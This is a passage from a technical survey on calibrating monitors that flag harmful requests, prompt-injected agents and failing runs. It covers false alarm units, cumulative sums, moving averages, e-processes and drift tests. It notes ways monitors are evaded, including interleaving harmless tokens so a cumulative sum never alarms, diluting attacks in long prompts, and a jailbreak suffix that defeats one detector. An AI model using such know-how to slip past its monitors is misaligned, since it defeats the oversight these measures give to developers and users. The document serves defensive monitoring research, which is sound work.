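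| Benchmark | Alarm unit | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | 5% target | 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | One input | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| LASR | One request | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Up to ten attempts at one case | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | One task template | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

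Gao had required at least 80% detection at both targets, and no monitor achieved it. At the 5% target, adding activations raised detection of high-stakes inputs by 26 percentage points over the text-only monitor's 37.8%, and detection of refusals by 11 points over its 61.3%. Activations did not measurably improve detection on AgentDojo.

A second AgentDojo probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% target it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the hidden instructions. At the 10% target, it detected four. The AUROC and the detection rate differ so much partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts cases with up to ten attempts. A harmful attempt that scores above 92% of harmless attempts contributes to a high AUROC, but to raise an alarm it has to score above the highest harmless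 attempt in nearly every calibration case.

### Why the thresholds failed

On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had too few calibration units to set a threshold for either target. This can happen even with plenty of raw data. In the benchmark's test set, for example, 173 valid runs produced 2,237 scored actions, but these came from only 28 harmless templates.

A small calibration set also limited the results on Models Under Pressure. With 69 harmless inputs, the only threshold that qualified for the 5% target was the highest calibration score, and the actual false alarm rate was under 1%. The monitor therefore achieved its 64% detection rate with far fewer false alarms than the target allows, and a larger calibration set would probably have raised the detection rate.

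More data would not have been enough for LASR, because the scores were poorly separated at the top of the range. Gao also tried plain percentile thresholds, which omit the safety margin for a finite sample. At the 10% target, detection rose to 81%, but false alarms rose to 11.4%. At the 5% target, detection was still only 75%. Too many of the requests the model later refused scored no higher than the top few percent of those it answered. A better probe might separate them, but Gao had mixed results when training one specifically for low false alarm rates. The problem was worse on AgentDojo, where the activation probe detected only 2 of 38 cases at the 5% target.

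On AgentDojo, the calibration also failed to carry over to the test data. The activation probe's threshold for the 10% target was the fifth-highest of 100 harmless maxima. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, about 4 of the 75 harmless test cases would have scored above it, but 14 did. That is a false alarm rate of 18.7%, and the other two monitors reached 20.0%. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce 14 or more only 0.17% of the time. The test used different user tasks from the calibration set, so a difference between those tasks is a likely cause.

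Such failures are common but not inevitable. De Negri and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of normal responses, and these flagged 4.5–5.6% on test prompts from the same sources and less than 1% on held-out sources. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) took thresholds from a benchmark of harmful conversations and applied them to about 1,000 ordinary chat sessions. One detector flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of the sessions, depending on the benchmark version, while two others flagged none. Those thresholds were chosen to detect 90% of the harmful conversations, with no limit on false alarms.

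A developer can also cause the mismatch by calibrating on the probe's own training data. Raghav used training episodes to set a threshold for a 5% false alarm rate per episode, but the probe then flagged 29% of harmless test episodes.

Gao's results are better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they occur. The tests on the two agent benchmarks used one small open model, one of its layers and, for AgentDojo, one type of attack. Both also fell slightly short of minimum sizes that Gao had set beforehand. AgentDojo had 38 harmful test cases instead of 40, and ST-WebAgentBench had 28 harmless templates instead of 29. For the other two benchmarks, Gao had seen earlier results before finalizing the analysis. About a fifth of the LASR test requests also appeared in its training set, but removing them changed detection by less than two percentage points.

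The biggest reservation is that Gao's unit for AgentDojo suits a system that retries its tasks, while most deployed agents probably run a task once. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any harmless attempt scored above the threshold. When Gao recalibrated using only the first attempt at each case, the text-only and combined monitors had false alarm rates of 8.8% and 11.8% at the 10% target, instead of 20.0%. Those rates represent three and four false alarms among 34 cases, too few to show that the calibration worked, but the large excess appeared only with all ten attempts. Detection was even less stable, with the combined monitor's rate at the 10% target ranging from 0% to 96% across the ten possible single-attempt versions of the test.

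### Tasks that attract most of the alarms

A per-task guarantee still applies only to the average over all kinds of task. In AgentDojo, both of the text-only monitor's false alarms at the 5% target came from tasks in the workplace chat app Slack. The false alarm rate was 14.3% on Slack tasks and 2.7% overall. All of the correct detections also came from Slack tasks, so the monitor raised no alarms on any other kind of task.

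Length is one reason for such differences. Suppose 90% of harmless tasks have 5 steps, 10% have 100 steps, and each step independently has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The false alarm rate per task is then 0.5% for short tasks and 9.5% for long ones, so the long tasks produce about two thirds of all false alarms. De Negri and colleagues found that their probes also flagged a larger share of tokens later in normal responses, so the effect of length is stronger than this calculation implies.

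Another reason is that some legitimate work looks like the harm. Raghav's probe responds when an agent is about to reveal a secret, whether or not the agent has permission. In new episodes where the rules allowed sharing, the probe flagged 35 of 36 disclosures made immediately after the agent read the secret. An agent whose job includes handing out credentials would trigger it constantly. The same pattern appears in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), which tested a scam detector on 76 harmless conversations written to open like scams. The detector raised five false alarms, two of them in the ten conversations that began with a message to a wrong number. None came from the 28 conversations with recruiters, online sellers or support staff.

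Separate thresholds for each kind of task would help. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets one for each robot task, at the 90th percentile of the highest scores in that task's calibration runs. Gao had too few cases to do the same for AgentDojo's groups. A large service could probably collect enough cases for its most common uses, but would still have to rely on the average for rare ones.

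### Choosing the alarm unit

The right unit for counting false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. Raghav points out that if each alarm sends a single call to a reviewer, the rate per call gives the workload. If an alarm halts the agent, the rate per task matters, because the user loses the whole task whether one step or ten exceeded the threshold. If an alarm can suspend an account, the unit should be a user's entire activity over some period. For someone who has 200 harmless conversations a year, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per conversation gives an 18% chance of at least one false alarm that year, assuming false alarms are independent across conversations.

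A monitor can have more than one threshold, each calibrated on its own unit. Raghav suggests a low threshold per call, which sends the call for a closer check before it takes effect, and a much higher one per task, which halts the agent.

Making the unit larger than necessary reduces detection, because the threshold rises with the number of chances for a false alarm. It also means the same records yield fewer independent calibration examples. Retries should therefore count towards the unit only if the deployed system retries, and a task that a reviewer examines as a whole should count once, however many alarms it raises.

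Some activities, such as a chat that continues for months or an agent that runs in the background, have no natural end, so they need a false alarm rate per day or per thousand steps. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tested alarms that predict when a driver will take over from a driver-assistance system. A threshold meant to give false alarms in 5% of short intervals gave them in 5.3% of those intervals, but in 10.0% of the longer windows made up of them. A driver would notice the rate per hour of driving, which neither figure measures.

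For tasks that do end, the calibration tasks should be as long as the tasks the detector will monitor in use. If a developer calibrates for a 5% false alarm rate per task on ten-step tasks and the agent later takes on hundred-step tasks, each new task is as long as ten old ones. If the steps are independent, about 40% of the new tasks would raise a false alarm.

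## Accumulating evidence across tokens and turns

A monitor that scores an answer while the model writes it can raise an alarm at any token, so one unusual word may stop a harmless answer. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a novelist who wants believable names for fictional diseases and is considering "Neo-Ebola". A probe trained with Anthropic's published method flagged the request because of words like that one. A higher threshold would prevent this false alarm, but the monitor would then miss harmful answers in which many tokens score fairly high but none very high. Process engineers have faced the same problem with small, lasting faults since the 1950s, and they solve it by accumulating evidence over many observations.

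### Average run length

For a monitor that runs continuously, engineers usually report the average run length, which is the mean number of observations before an alarm. It should be large while nothing is wrong, since any alarm then is false, and small after a change. The number of observations between the change and the alarm is called the detection delay.

The Shewhart chart, the original control chart, judges each observation alone. With its usual limits at three standard deviations, 0.135% of normal observations fall beyond each limit by chance. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* calculates the average run length before a false alarm as 1/(2 × 0.00135), or about 370 observations. Half of runs end in a false alarm within 257 observations, and nearly a quarter within 100.

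An activation monitor needs only the upper limit, and dropping the lower one doubles the average run length to 741 tokens. Even so, if token scores were independent, about half of harmless 500-token answers would raise a false alarm, because the chance of one compounds across tokens as it does across an agent's steps.

The chart is also slow to detect small changes. If harmful text raises every token's score by one standard deviation, each token has a 2.3% chance of crossing the upper limit, so the alarm comes after 44 tokens on average.

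### Moving averages and cumulative sums

An exponentially weighted moving average smooths the scores before comparing them with a limit. If x_t is the score of token t, measured in standard deviations from the harmless average, then

m_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)m_{t−1}.

The average starts at its normal value, here zero. With λ = 0.1, a new token makes up 10% of the average, and the weight of every earlier token shrinks by 10%. If the scores are independent, m_t has a standard deviation of √(λ/(2 − λ)), or 0.23, so a limit at three standard deviations is 0.69. When the average is at zero, a single token would have to score 6.9 to cross this limit. Without noise, a lasting rise of one standard deviation in the scores would cross it at the 12th token.

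The statistician E. S. Page proposed a different method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM):

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t ≥ h.

The allowance k makes the sum tend to fall while the scores are normal. The floor at zero prevents a long harmless stretch from pushing the sum so low that it would hide a later attack. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting k to half the shift that the engineer wants to detect quickly.

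This choice follows from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a score in harmful text divided by its probability in harmless text. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, and harmful scores follow the same curve centred on δ. The logarithm of the ratio for a score x is then δ(x − δ/2). When k = δ/2, the cumulative sum adds x − δ/2 for each token, which is the same quantity without the constant factor δ.

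The table shows both methods on ten invented tokens, with k = 0.5, h = 5 and λ = 0.1. The first four tokens are harmless, although one of them is an alarming word. Harmful text starts at token 5.

| Token | Score x_t | x_t − k | Cumulative sum (alarm at 5) | Moving average (alarm above 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.34 |
| 3 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 1.1 | 0.19 |
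| 4 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 0.73 |

A Shewhart chart with its limit at 3 would raise a false alarm on the alarming word at token 2 and miss all the harmful tokens. The other two methods raise no alarm on that word and raise one at token 10, five tokens after the harmful text began.

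JMP, a maker of statistics software, has published average run lengths for the Shewhart chart and for a cumulative sum with the same settings, k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and raises fewer false alarms. These figures are for charts that look for shifts in both directions, and JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026) explains how they relate to one-sided charts. An activation monitor looks only for high scores, so it runs about twice as long before a false alarm and detects shifts with almost the same delay.

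Accumulation helps little when each observation already provides strong evidence. At a shift of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster than a running sum. Single tokens rarely provide such strong evidence, but a classifier that reads a whole turn may, and a threshold on each turn could then be enough. A running sum across turns is more useful against a user who spreads a request over many mildly suspicious messages, though at one standard deviation per turn the alarm would still take about ten turns. If the first message looks suspicious, the developer can shorten the delay by starting the sum above zero, which engineers call a head start.

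An attacker can also exploit the allowance by mixing harmless tokens with harmful ones. If each harmful token scores 2 and is followed by four harmless tokens that score 0, the average score is 0.4, which is below an allowance of k = 0.5. The sum rises to 1.5 after each harmful token and falls back to zero over the next four, so it never reaches the alarm level.

### Smoothing in Constitutional Classifiers++

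Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores of Anthropic's probe. During training, they average the scores over the latest 16 tokens. During operation, they use an exponentially weighted moving average, because it requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

Training a probe to score unfinished answers is also difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which would push its score towards 50%, too high for a harmless opening.

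The researchers therefore give each position in the exchange a weight. If s̄_t is the average score over the 16 tokens ending at token t, and L_t is the usual training loss at that position, they minimise

Σₜ wₜLₜ, with wₜ = exp(s̄ₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(s̄ᵤ/τ).

They set τ to 1, so a position that scores 3 has about 1,100 times the weight of one that scores −4. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the harmless opening a low score with almost no increase in loss, provided that it scores the harmful part high. In a harmless exchange, any high-scoring passage dominates the loss, so training strongly discourages high scores. This matches how the system works in use, where one flag is enough to stop the rest of the answer.

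They tested these choices on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges written by people, with each threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the share of attacks that succeeded, and the two together lowered it most. A window of about 16 tokens worked best. Detection was worse without smoothing and also with much longer windows, which dilute a short harmful passage just as averaging over a whole prompt does.

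They also tried training on the highest score reached so far, which is closer to the alarm rule, but this worked less well. Only the highest-scoring position then affects the probe's weights, which they note can make training difficult.

### Evidence from several segments

The weights in Anthropic's method grow exponentially with the score, so a few high-scoring windows can still dominate training. He et al. replaced the weighting with a plain average of the eight highest-scoring windows. For harmless training examples, they also penalized variation among the window scores, giving the most weight to high scores, to discourage isolated spikes. Applying the penalty to harmful examples as well made the probe worse, probably because real harm can appear in separate bursts.

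He and colleagues report a 35.55% gain in detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with strong probes that also score text as it arrives. They probably mean percentage points, because the 16.80% gain they report alongside it is a difference in points. That second gain is in a version of AUROC that covers only false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. On biology conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, this measure rose from 65.35% for Anthropic's method to 82.15% for theirs. Averaging the top windows accounted for about four fifths of that gain, and the penalty accounted for the rest. Ordinary AUROC again showed little of the improvement, rising only from 97.40% to 98.21%.

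The averaging does not require several regions of the text to support an alarm, although He et al. describe the method that way. The windows overlap, so the eight highest can all come from the same 23 tokens. A single high-scoring token falls within 16 windows and can raise all of the top eight. Both probes use the same kind of moving average in operation, so the improvement must come from the weights learned in the new training.

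The gain was also limited to certain subjects. On the high-stakes conversations that McKenzie and colleagues collected, the new method improved on Anthropic's by only 0.3 to 1.1 points on the logarithmic measure, and some simpler probes did better. Those conversations average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons-related ones, so they provide less text for accumulating evidence.

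Slower smoothing improved detection in operation. Of the four values of λ tested (0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7), 0.1 worked best, and each higher value was worse. The researchers did not test values below 0.1, which might work better still.

Accumulation cannot remove false alarms when harmless text scores high consistently. In a long technical discussion between experts, many tokens in a row may score high, which keeps the average high. Most of the probes also flagged players asking for strategy advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. On 448 harmless prompts built around alarming biology terms, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections, every probe and a fine-tuned language model did worse than on the main tests. These cases need better training examples or a second check that takes context into account.

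### Counting suspicious tokens

A simpler way to require more evidence is to wait for a fixed number of suspicious tokens. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to label each token of an answer as harmful or harmless while another model writes it. Their monitor stops the answer after a chosen number of harmful labels. As they raised this number from one towards ten, the share of alarms that were real increased from about 84% to 98%, and the detection rate fell from about 99% to 91%. About 44% of their examples are harmful, so these figures imply that the false alarm rate fell from roughly 15% to 1.5%.

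Unlike a cumulative sum, the count never goes down, so long harmless answers can reach the limit by chance. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless tokens, independently of each other, and stops an answer at the fifth flag. It would stop 0.4% of harmless 200-token answers but 97% of harmless 2,000-token answers. Counting has an advantage on Li and colleagues' data because the harmful answers average 416 words and the harmless ones 216. Subtracting an allowance for each token, as Page's method does, would remove most of this dependence on length.

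### Detecting when a hallucination begins

Most of these studies measure whether a monitor detects harm at all. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how many tokens pass between a model's first false or unsupported statement and the alarm. Human annotators had marked hallucinations in 943 of the 2,700 test answers. The detectors used 33 measurements per token, such as text statistics and the probabilities the model assigned to its words. They did not use activations, but a cumulative sum works the same way with a probe's score.

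Itkin first tried a cumulative sum that assumed a bell curve for each measurement. Its delay was about 41 tokens, worse than that of a linear classifier without any accumulation, because the assumed curves fitted the data badly. The learned version instead takes the probability p̂_t that a recurrent neural network gives for token t being hallucinated, converts it to log-odds, and adds it up:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(p̂_t/(1 − p̂_t)) − k).

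Here, k is halfway between the average log-odds for correct and for hallucinated tokens. The table shows the results when each detector raised one false alarm per 100 correct tokens on average.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the hallucination | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, each token alone | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Non-linear, each token alone | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Learned cumulative sum | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

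The learned sum has the shortest delay but catches the fewest hallucinations. A detector that catches only obvious cases will look fast, so the delays are not directly comparable. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delays were 56 to 66 tokens.

Adding a cumulative sum to the non-linear classifier cut its delay modestly, from 17.9 to 13.4 tokens. Replacing the linear classifier with the non-linear one had cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, almost three times as much. A developer with limited time should probably improve the score before refining how it accumulates.

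The false alarm rate was also far too high for a chat service. The answers averaged about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 correct tokens means roughly one per clean answer. Itkin calculates that limiting false alarms to 1% of clean answers would require a rate of about one in 10,000 tokens. At that rate, the detectors would presumably catch even fewer hallucinations.

Statistical theory gives an approximate minimum for the delay:

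minimum delay ≈ log γ / D.

In this formula, γ is the average run length without a change, and D is the average evidence per token after the change, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Itkin estimates D at 3.5, which gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens for γ = 100. The formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. For the one-sided cumulative sum in JMP's table, it gives about 14 observations, but the actual delay is 10.4. Still, an 11.5-token delay suggests that the score captures only part of the available evidence. Itkin estimates that the score captures 0.78 per token instead of 3.5, and recalibrating the probabilities made little difference. Itkin suggests that probes on a model's internal state might capture more evidence.

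### E-processes and the E-valuator

A cumulative sum will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. An e-process limits the probability of ever raising one, however long the monitor runs. It is a running score that starts at 1 and, on harmless data, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the monitor stops. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α on harmless data is at most α. To keep the probability of a false alarm to at most 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20.

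Suppose a verifier gives a low rating to 20% of the steps in successful agent runs and 60% of the steps in failed runs, independently at each step. The monitor starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 0.6/0.2 = 3 after each low rating and by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 after each high rating. In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, as in a fair bet, so the score has no tendency to grow. If the first five ratings are low, low, high, low and low, the score goes from 1 to 3, 9, 4.5, 13.5 and 40.5, and the monitor raises an alarm at the fifth step.

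The logarithm of this score is a cumulative sum without the floor at zero, so the simple version is slow to detect a run that goes wrong late. After 20 steps at the successful rate, the score has typically fallen to about 0.001, and it then takes about 18 steps at the failing rate to return to 1.

The E-valuator of Sadhuka and colleagues does not assume that steps are independent. Its score at each step is

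M_t = (likelihood of all ratings so far in failed runs) / (likelihood of all ratings so far in successful runs).

If both likelihoods are known exactly, no other e-process accumulates evidence against failed runs faster on average. In practice, the researchers estimate the ratio by training a classifier for each step on the ratings up to that point. The classifier gives the probability g that the run will succeed. If π is the overall share of successful runs, then

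M_t = [(1 − g)/g] × [π/(1 − π)].

Ville's guarantee does not cover errors in the estimated ratio, and a version with a threshold based on Ville's inequality exceeded its permitted false alarm rate on some datasets. The main version therefore applies the order-statistic rule to the highest M_t from each successful calibration run. The limit on false alarms then holds even if the estimated ratio is poor, although the monitor will detect fewer failures. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred calibration runs were enough for good results.

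The E-valuator also stopped failing runs earlier than the alternatives in tests. On mathematics problems with a 30% false alarm target, it stopped them after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. Stopping runs early preserved 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

### One threshold against a sequential test

Schirmer and colleagues reached a different conclusion about speed. They compared two versions of the E-valuator against a single threshold on the raw score, calibrated either by conformal risk control or with a confidence bound. All the monitors used the same scores and calibration data.

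The single threshold detected fewer failures in some settings. On mathematics problems, the E-valuator caught more wrong solutions overall, although its calibrated version caught about as many as the confidence-bound threshold. The calibrated E-valuator also detected more harmful conversations than the other methods in Anthropic's red-teaming data, but the single threshold detected more on FineHarm.

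Its alarms came earlier than the E-valuator's on every dataset. On the mathematics problems, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while the E-valuator flagged them much later. Earlier alarms matter when a model streams its answer, because the user has already read everything before the alarm.

The averages do not prove that the single threshold would be faster on the same failure, because each average includes only the failures that monitor caught. Suppose 100 failed runs have ten steps each. Monitor A catches 50 of them at step 5. Monitor B catches the same 50 at step 5 and another 30 at step 9. B's average delay is 6.5 steps and A's is 5, although B is never later than A on any run. If missed runs count as ten steps, B's average is 7.2 and A's is 7.5, so B looks faster. A difference of this kind may explain part of the disagreement with Sadhuka and colleagues, who also used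 different models and verifiers. A fairer comparison would report the share of all failures each monitor has caught by each step.

A single threshold is also easier to maintain. The E-valuator requires labelled failures as well as successes, and enough runs of every length to train a classifier for each step. Developers of misuse monitors rarely have many labelled attacks. For most of them, a smoothed score with one calibrated threshold is therefore the better starting point, and a sequential test is worth adding if it catches more held-out attacks.

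### Correlated tokens and calibration on whole sequences

The published run lengths assume that observations are independent. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* states this assumption for its moving-average tables. The scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the assumption does not hold for them.

Smoothing makes the error worse. If tokens are correlated as in the earlier 100-token average example, with correlation starting at 0.9 between neighbours, a moving average with λ = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 0.23. About 17% of harmless tokens would then exceed the limit of 0.69, compared with the intended 0.135%.

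Formulas that allow for correlation can be just as misleading. In Itkin's data, the learned scores of neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94. The formula for independent scores predicted a delay of 5.9 tokens and the standard correction for correlation predicted about 126, but the measured delay was 11.5. The correction assumes that a detector runs for much longer than the correlation lasts, but this one usually raised its alarm within about half as long as the correlation lasted.

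A developer can avoid these formulas by calibrating on whole conversations, just as with an agent's whole tasks. For each harmless conversation, the developer records the highest value that the moving average or cumulative sum reaches. The developer has to choose the probe, the smoothing rate λ or the allowance k, and the starting value beforehand, using separate data. Correlation between tokens then does not affect the guarantee, and a false alarm rate per conversation is easier to interpret than an average run length in tokens.

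For an agent that runs without a natural end, the developer can estimate the average run length by replaying harmless logs and dividing the number of tokens by the number of false alarms. The developer then raises h until the estimate is long enough. An estimate based on 100 independent false alarms has a margin of error of about 20%, so confirming an average run length of 10,000 tokens to that precision takes about a million harmless tokens. Alarms that occur close together usually have the same cause and should count as one, so in practice the logs have to be longer.

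## When the traffic changes

A threshold set on last month's conversations gives a known false alarm rate only while new conversations resemble them. Traffic changes when a company launches a product in another country, when students go back to school, or when a new jailbreak spreads. The effect of this drift depends on which part of the traffic changes.

### Harmless traffic, harmful traffic and the mix

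The table uses the service with a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. It starts with the monitor that has a 1% false alarm rate and a 60% detection rate, then shows one change at a time.

| Change | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 60% | 10,059 | 0.6% |
| A tenth of harmless traffic becomes security work, with a 10% false alarm rate | 1.9% | 60% | 19,058 | 0.3% |
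| Half of the attackers adopt a jailbreak that the monitor detects 20% of the time | 1% | 40% | 10,039 | 0.4% |
| Ten times as many attacks, of the same kinds | 1% | 60% | 10,590 | 5.7% |

New kinds of harmless traffic affect only the false alarm rate, and new kinds of attack affect only the detection rate. If attacks become more common but look the same as before, both rates stay the same, but a larger share of alarms are real. Statisticians call this label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that real drift is often a mixture. In a flu season, more people are ill, but the symptoms may also change as the virus mutates. Similarly, a popular jailbreak makes attacks more common and changes what they look like.

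Some of the three changes are easier to notice than others. The security work nearly doubles the number of alarms. The new jailbreak removes only 20 alarms a day, while chance typically moves the daily count by about 100.

There is good evidence that new harmless traffic can make a threshold unreliable. Thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set on curated instructions gave far too many false alarms on prompts from real users. Gao reports a false alarm rate of 18.7% on AgentDojo for a threshold with a calculated upper limit of 8.9%. Drift can also lower the false alarm rate. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), 10% of ordinary training text exceeded a probe threshold, compared with 12.7% of chat instructions and only 3.8% of answers containing many numbers.

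In many of these cases the score still separates harmful from harmless inputs, and only the threshold is wrong. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) by measuring how often the model accepts tokens suggested by a smaller one. The normal acceptance rate ranged from about 0.68 on news summaries to 0.83 on maths problems, but the average rate with a trigger was far below the normal range for every kind of text.

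However, correcting the threshold also lowers the detection rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset their linear probe's threshold on real prompts, its average detection rate across 12 kinds of jailbreak fell from 95% to 71% on Llama 2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna, another open model. The earlier rates had depended on a threshold that was too low for real traffic.

Their results also show how much detection can depend on the form of an attack. They tested 850 harmful requests with and without a suffix that helps a request get past a model's refusals. On Llama 3, a detector that compares activations with those of known prompts caught 97% of the plain requests but 0.7% of the requests with the suffix.

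### Short training prompts and long real ones

The best-documented case from a commercial product is a change in prompt length. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their Gemini probes on short prompts and set every threshold on short prompts, but users can submit about a million tokens. To test the probes on long prompts, the researchers had Gemini recall code repositories related to a request, then placed the request before, after or among them. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

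| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens, 20 sets of weights | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention over all tokens, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

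The first two probes failed because the rest of the prompt diluted the attack. They also had the fewest false alarms on long prompts, so a developer who tracked only false alarms would not have noticed that the probes were missing nearly every attack.

The new pooling rule fixed most of this. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so text outside the window cannot dilute the request's score. Using only the highest-scoring individual tokens also prevents dilution, but one such probe flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

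Training on more varied data worked about as well as using a better pooling rule. Training an attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive, partly because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. The better pooling rule is therefore the obvious first step for most developers.

Neither repair solved the other problems. The window probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, and the attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29%, even though the training data for both included such conversations.

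A developer can also train on examples from the service itself. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes with 32 such examples, half high-stakes and half low-stakes. Even with 256 examples, a probe first trained on synthetic conversations did better than one trained only on the service's examples. These gains are in AUROC, not in detection at a fixed false alarm rate. Retraining changes every score, so the developer has to calibrate a new threshold.

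Adding examples of a new attack can also weaken detection of old ones. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious prompts in their comparison detector's reference set with examples of the suffix attack. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 attacks fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the change did not improve detection of the suffix attack, and average detection of the others fell from 47% to 10%. Developers should therefore retest the detector against all known attacks after each such change.

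### Testing for drift

The simplest check compares recent scores with the calibration scores. A two-sample test calculates how often two samples from the same traffic would differ at least this much. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a common choice, compares the share of each sample that falls below each score and uses the largest difference.

That test is a poor match for a monitor, whose alarms depend on the top of the score range. With 10,000 scores in each sample, it reports drift at the usual 5% significance level if the largest difference exceeds about 1.9 percentage points. If the false alarm rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the difference at the threshold is only one point, so the test will usually miss it. Counting alarms works better, because a rise from 100 to 200 in 10,000 conversations is much larger than chance would produce.

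The limits of a drift test need calibration too. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a test that compares the average of 500 validation runs with the average of the latest 100. If the developer sets the test's limit by comparing two halves of the validation data, it flags unchanged behaviour about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%. This happens because an average of 100 runs varies more than an average of 250. Drawing samples of 500 and 100 runs during calibration fixes the error.

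Repeated testing also causes false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns that someone who tests every day at the 5% level will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year. The expected number is about 18. The developer could divide the 5% among all future tests, but Podkopaev and Ramdas show that this makes real changes much harder to detect. Under one division they consider, the test on day 100 would use a significance level of about 0.0003%.

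A conformal test martingale allows continuous checking without this loss. It works like the e-process described earlier for stopping agents that are likely to fail. The developer ranks each new score among the earlier ones and converts the rank to a p-value, with higher scores getting smaller p-values. Without drift, the p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The developer then places imaginary bets that the next p-value will be small. Suppose the stake starts at 1, and each bet multiplies it by 1.5 if the p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. Without drift, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, as with an e-process. If scores rise so that 70% of p-values are below 0.5, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 40 conversations.

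The new scores also join the ranking, so eventually they no longer look high. If drift is slow enough, the stake may never grow much. *WATCH* (2025) describes earlier work that used these martingales to decide when to retrain a model and develops a weighted version for monitoring deployed AI systems.

### Monitoring by betting

A test on one score cannot detect drift that leaves the score unchanged. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the test learn what to look for as data arrive. Before each observation xₜ, a classifier trained on the earlier ones provides a function fₜ that should be higher after a change. The return on the bet is

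rₜ = fₜ(xₜ) − (average of fₜ over a calibration set),

and the accumulated evidence is

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ), starting from M₀ = 0,

where λ is the size of the bet. The 1 added at each step is a fresh stake in case drift begins at that observation. Without drift, the returns average about zero and Mₜ grows by about 1 per observation on average. If the alarm level is 1,000, the average run length before a false alarm is therefore at least about 1,000. If M is 50 when a change makes every λrₜ equal to 0.1, the alarm comes 30 observations later.

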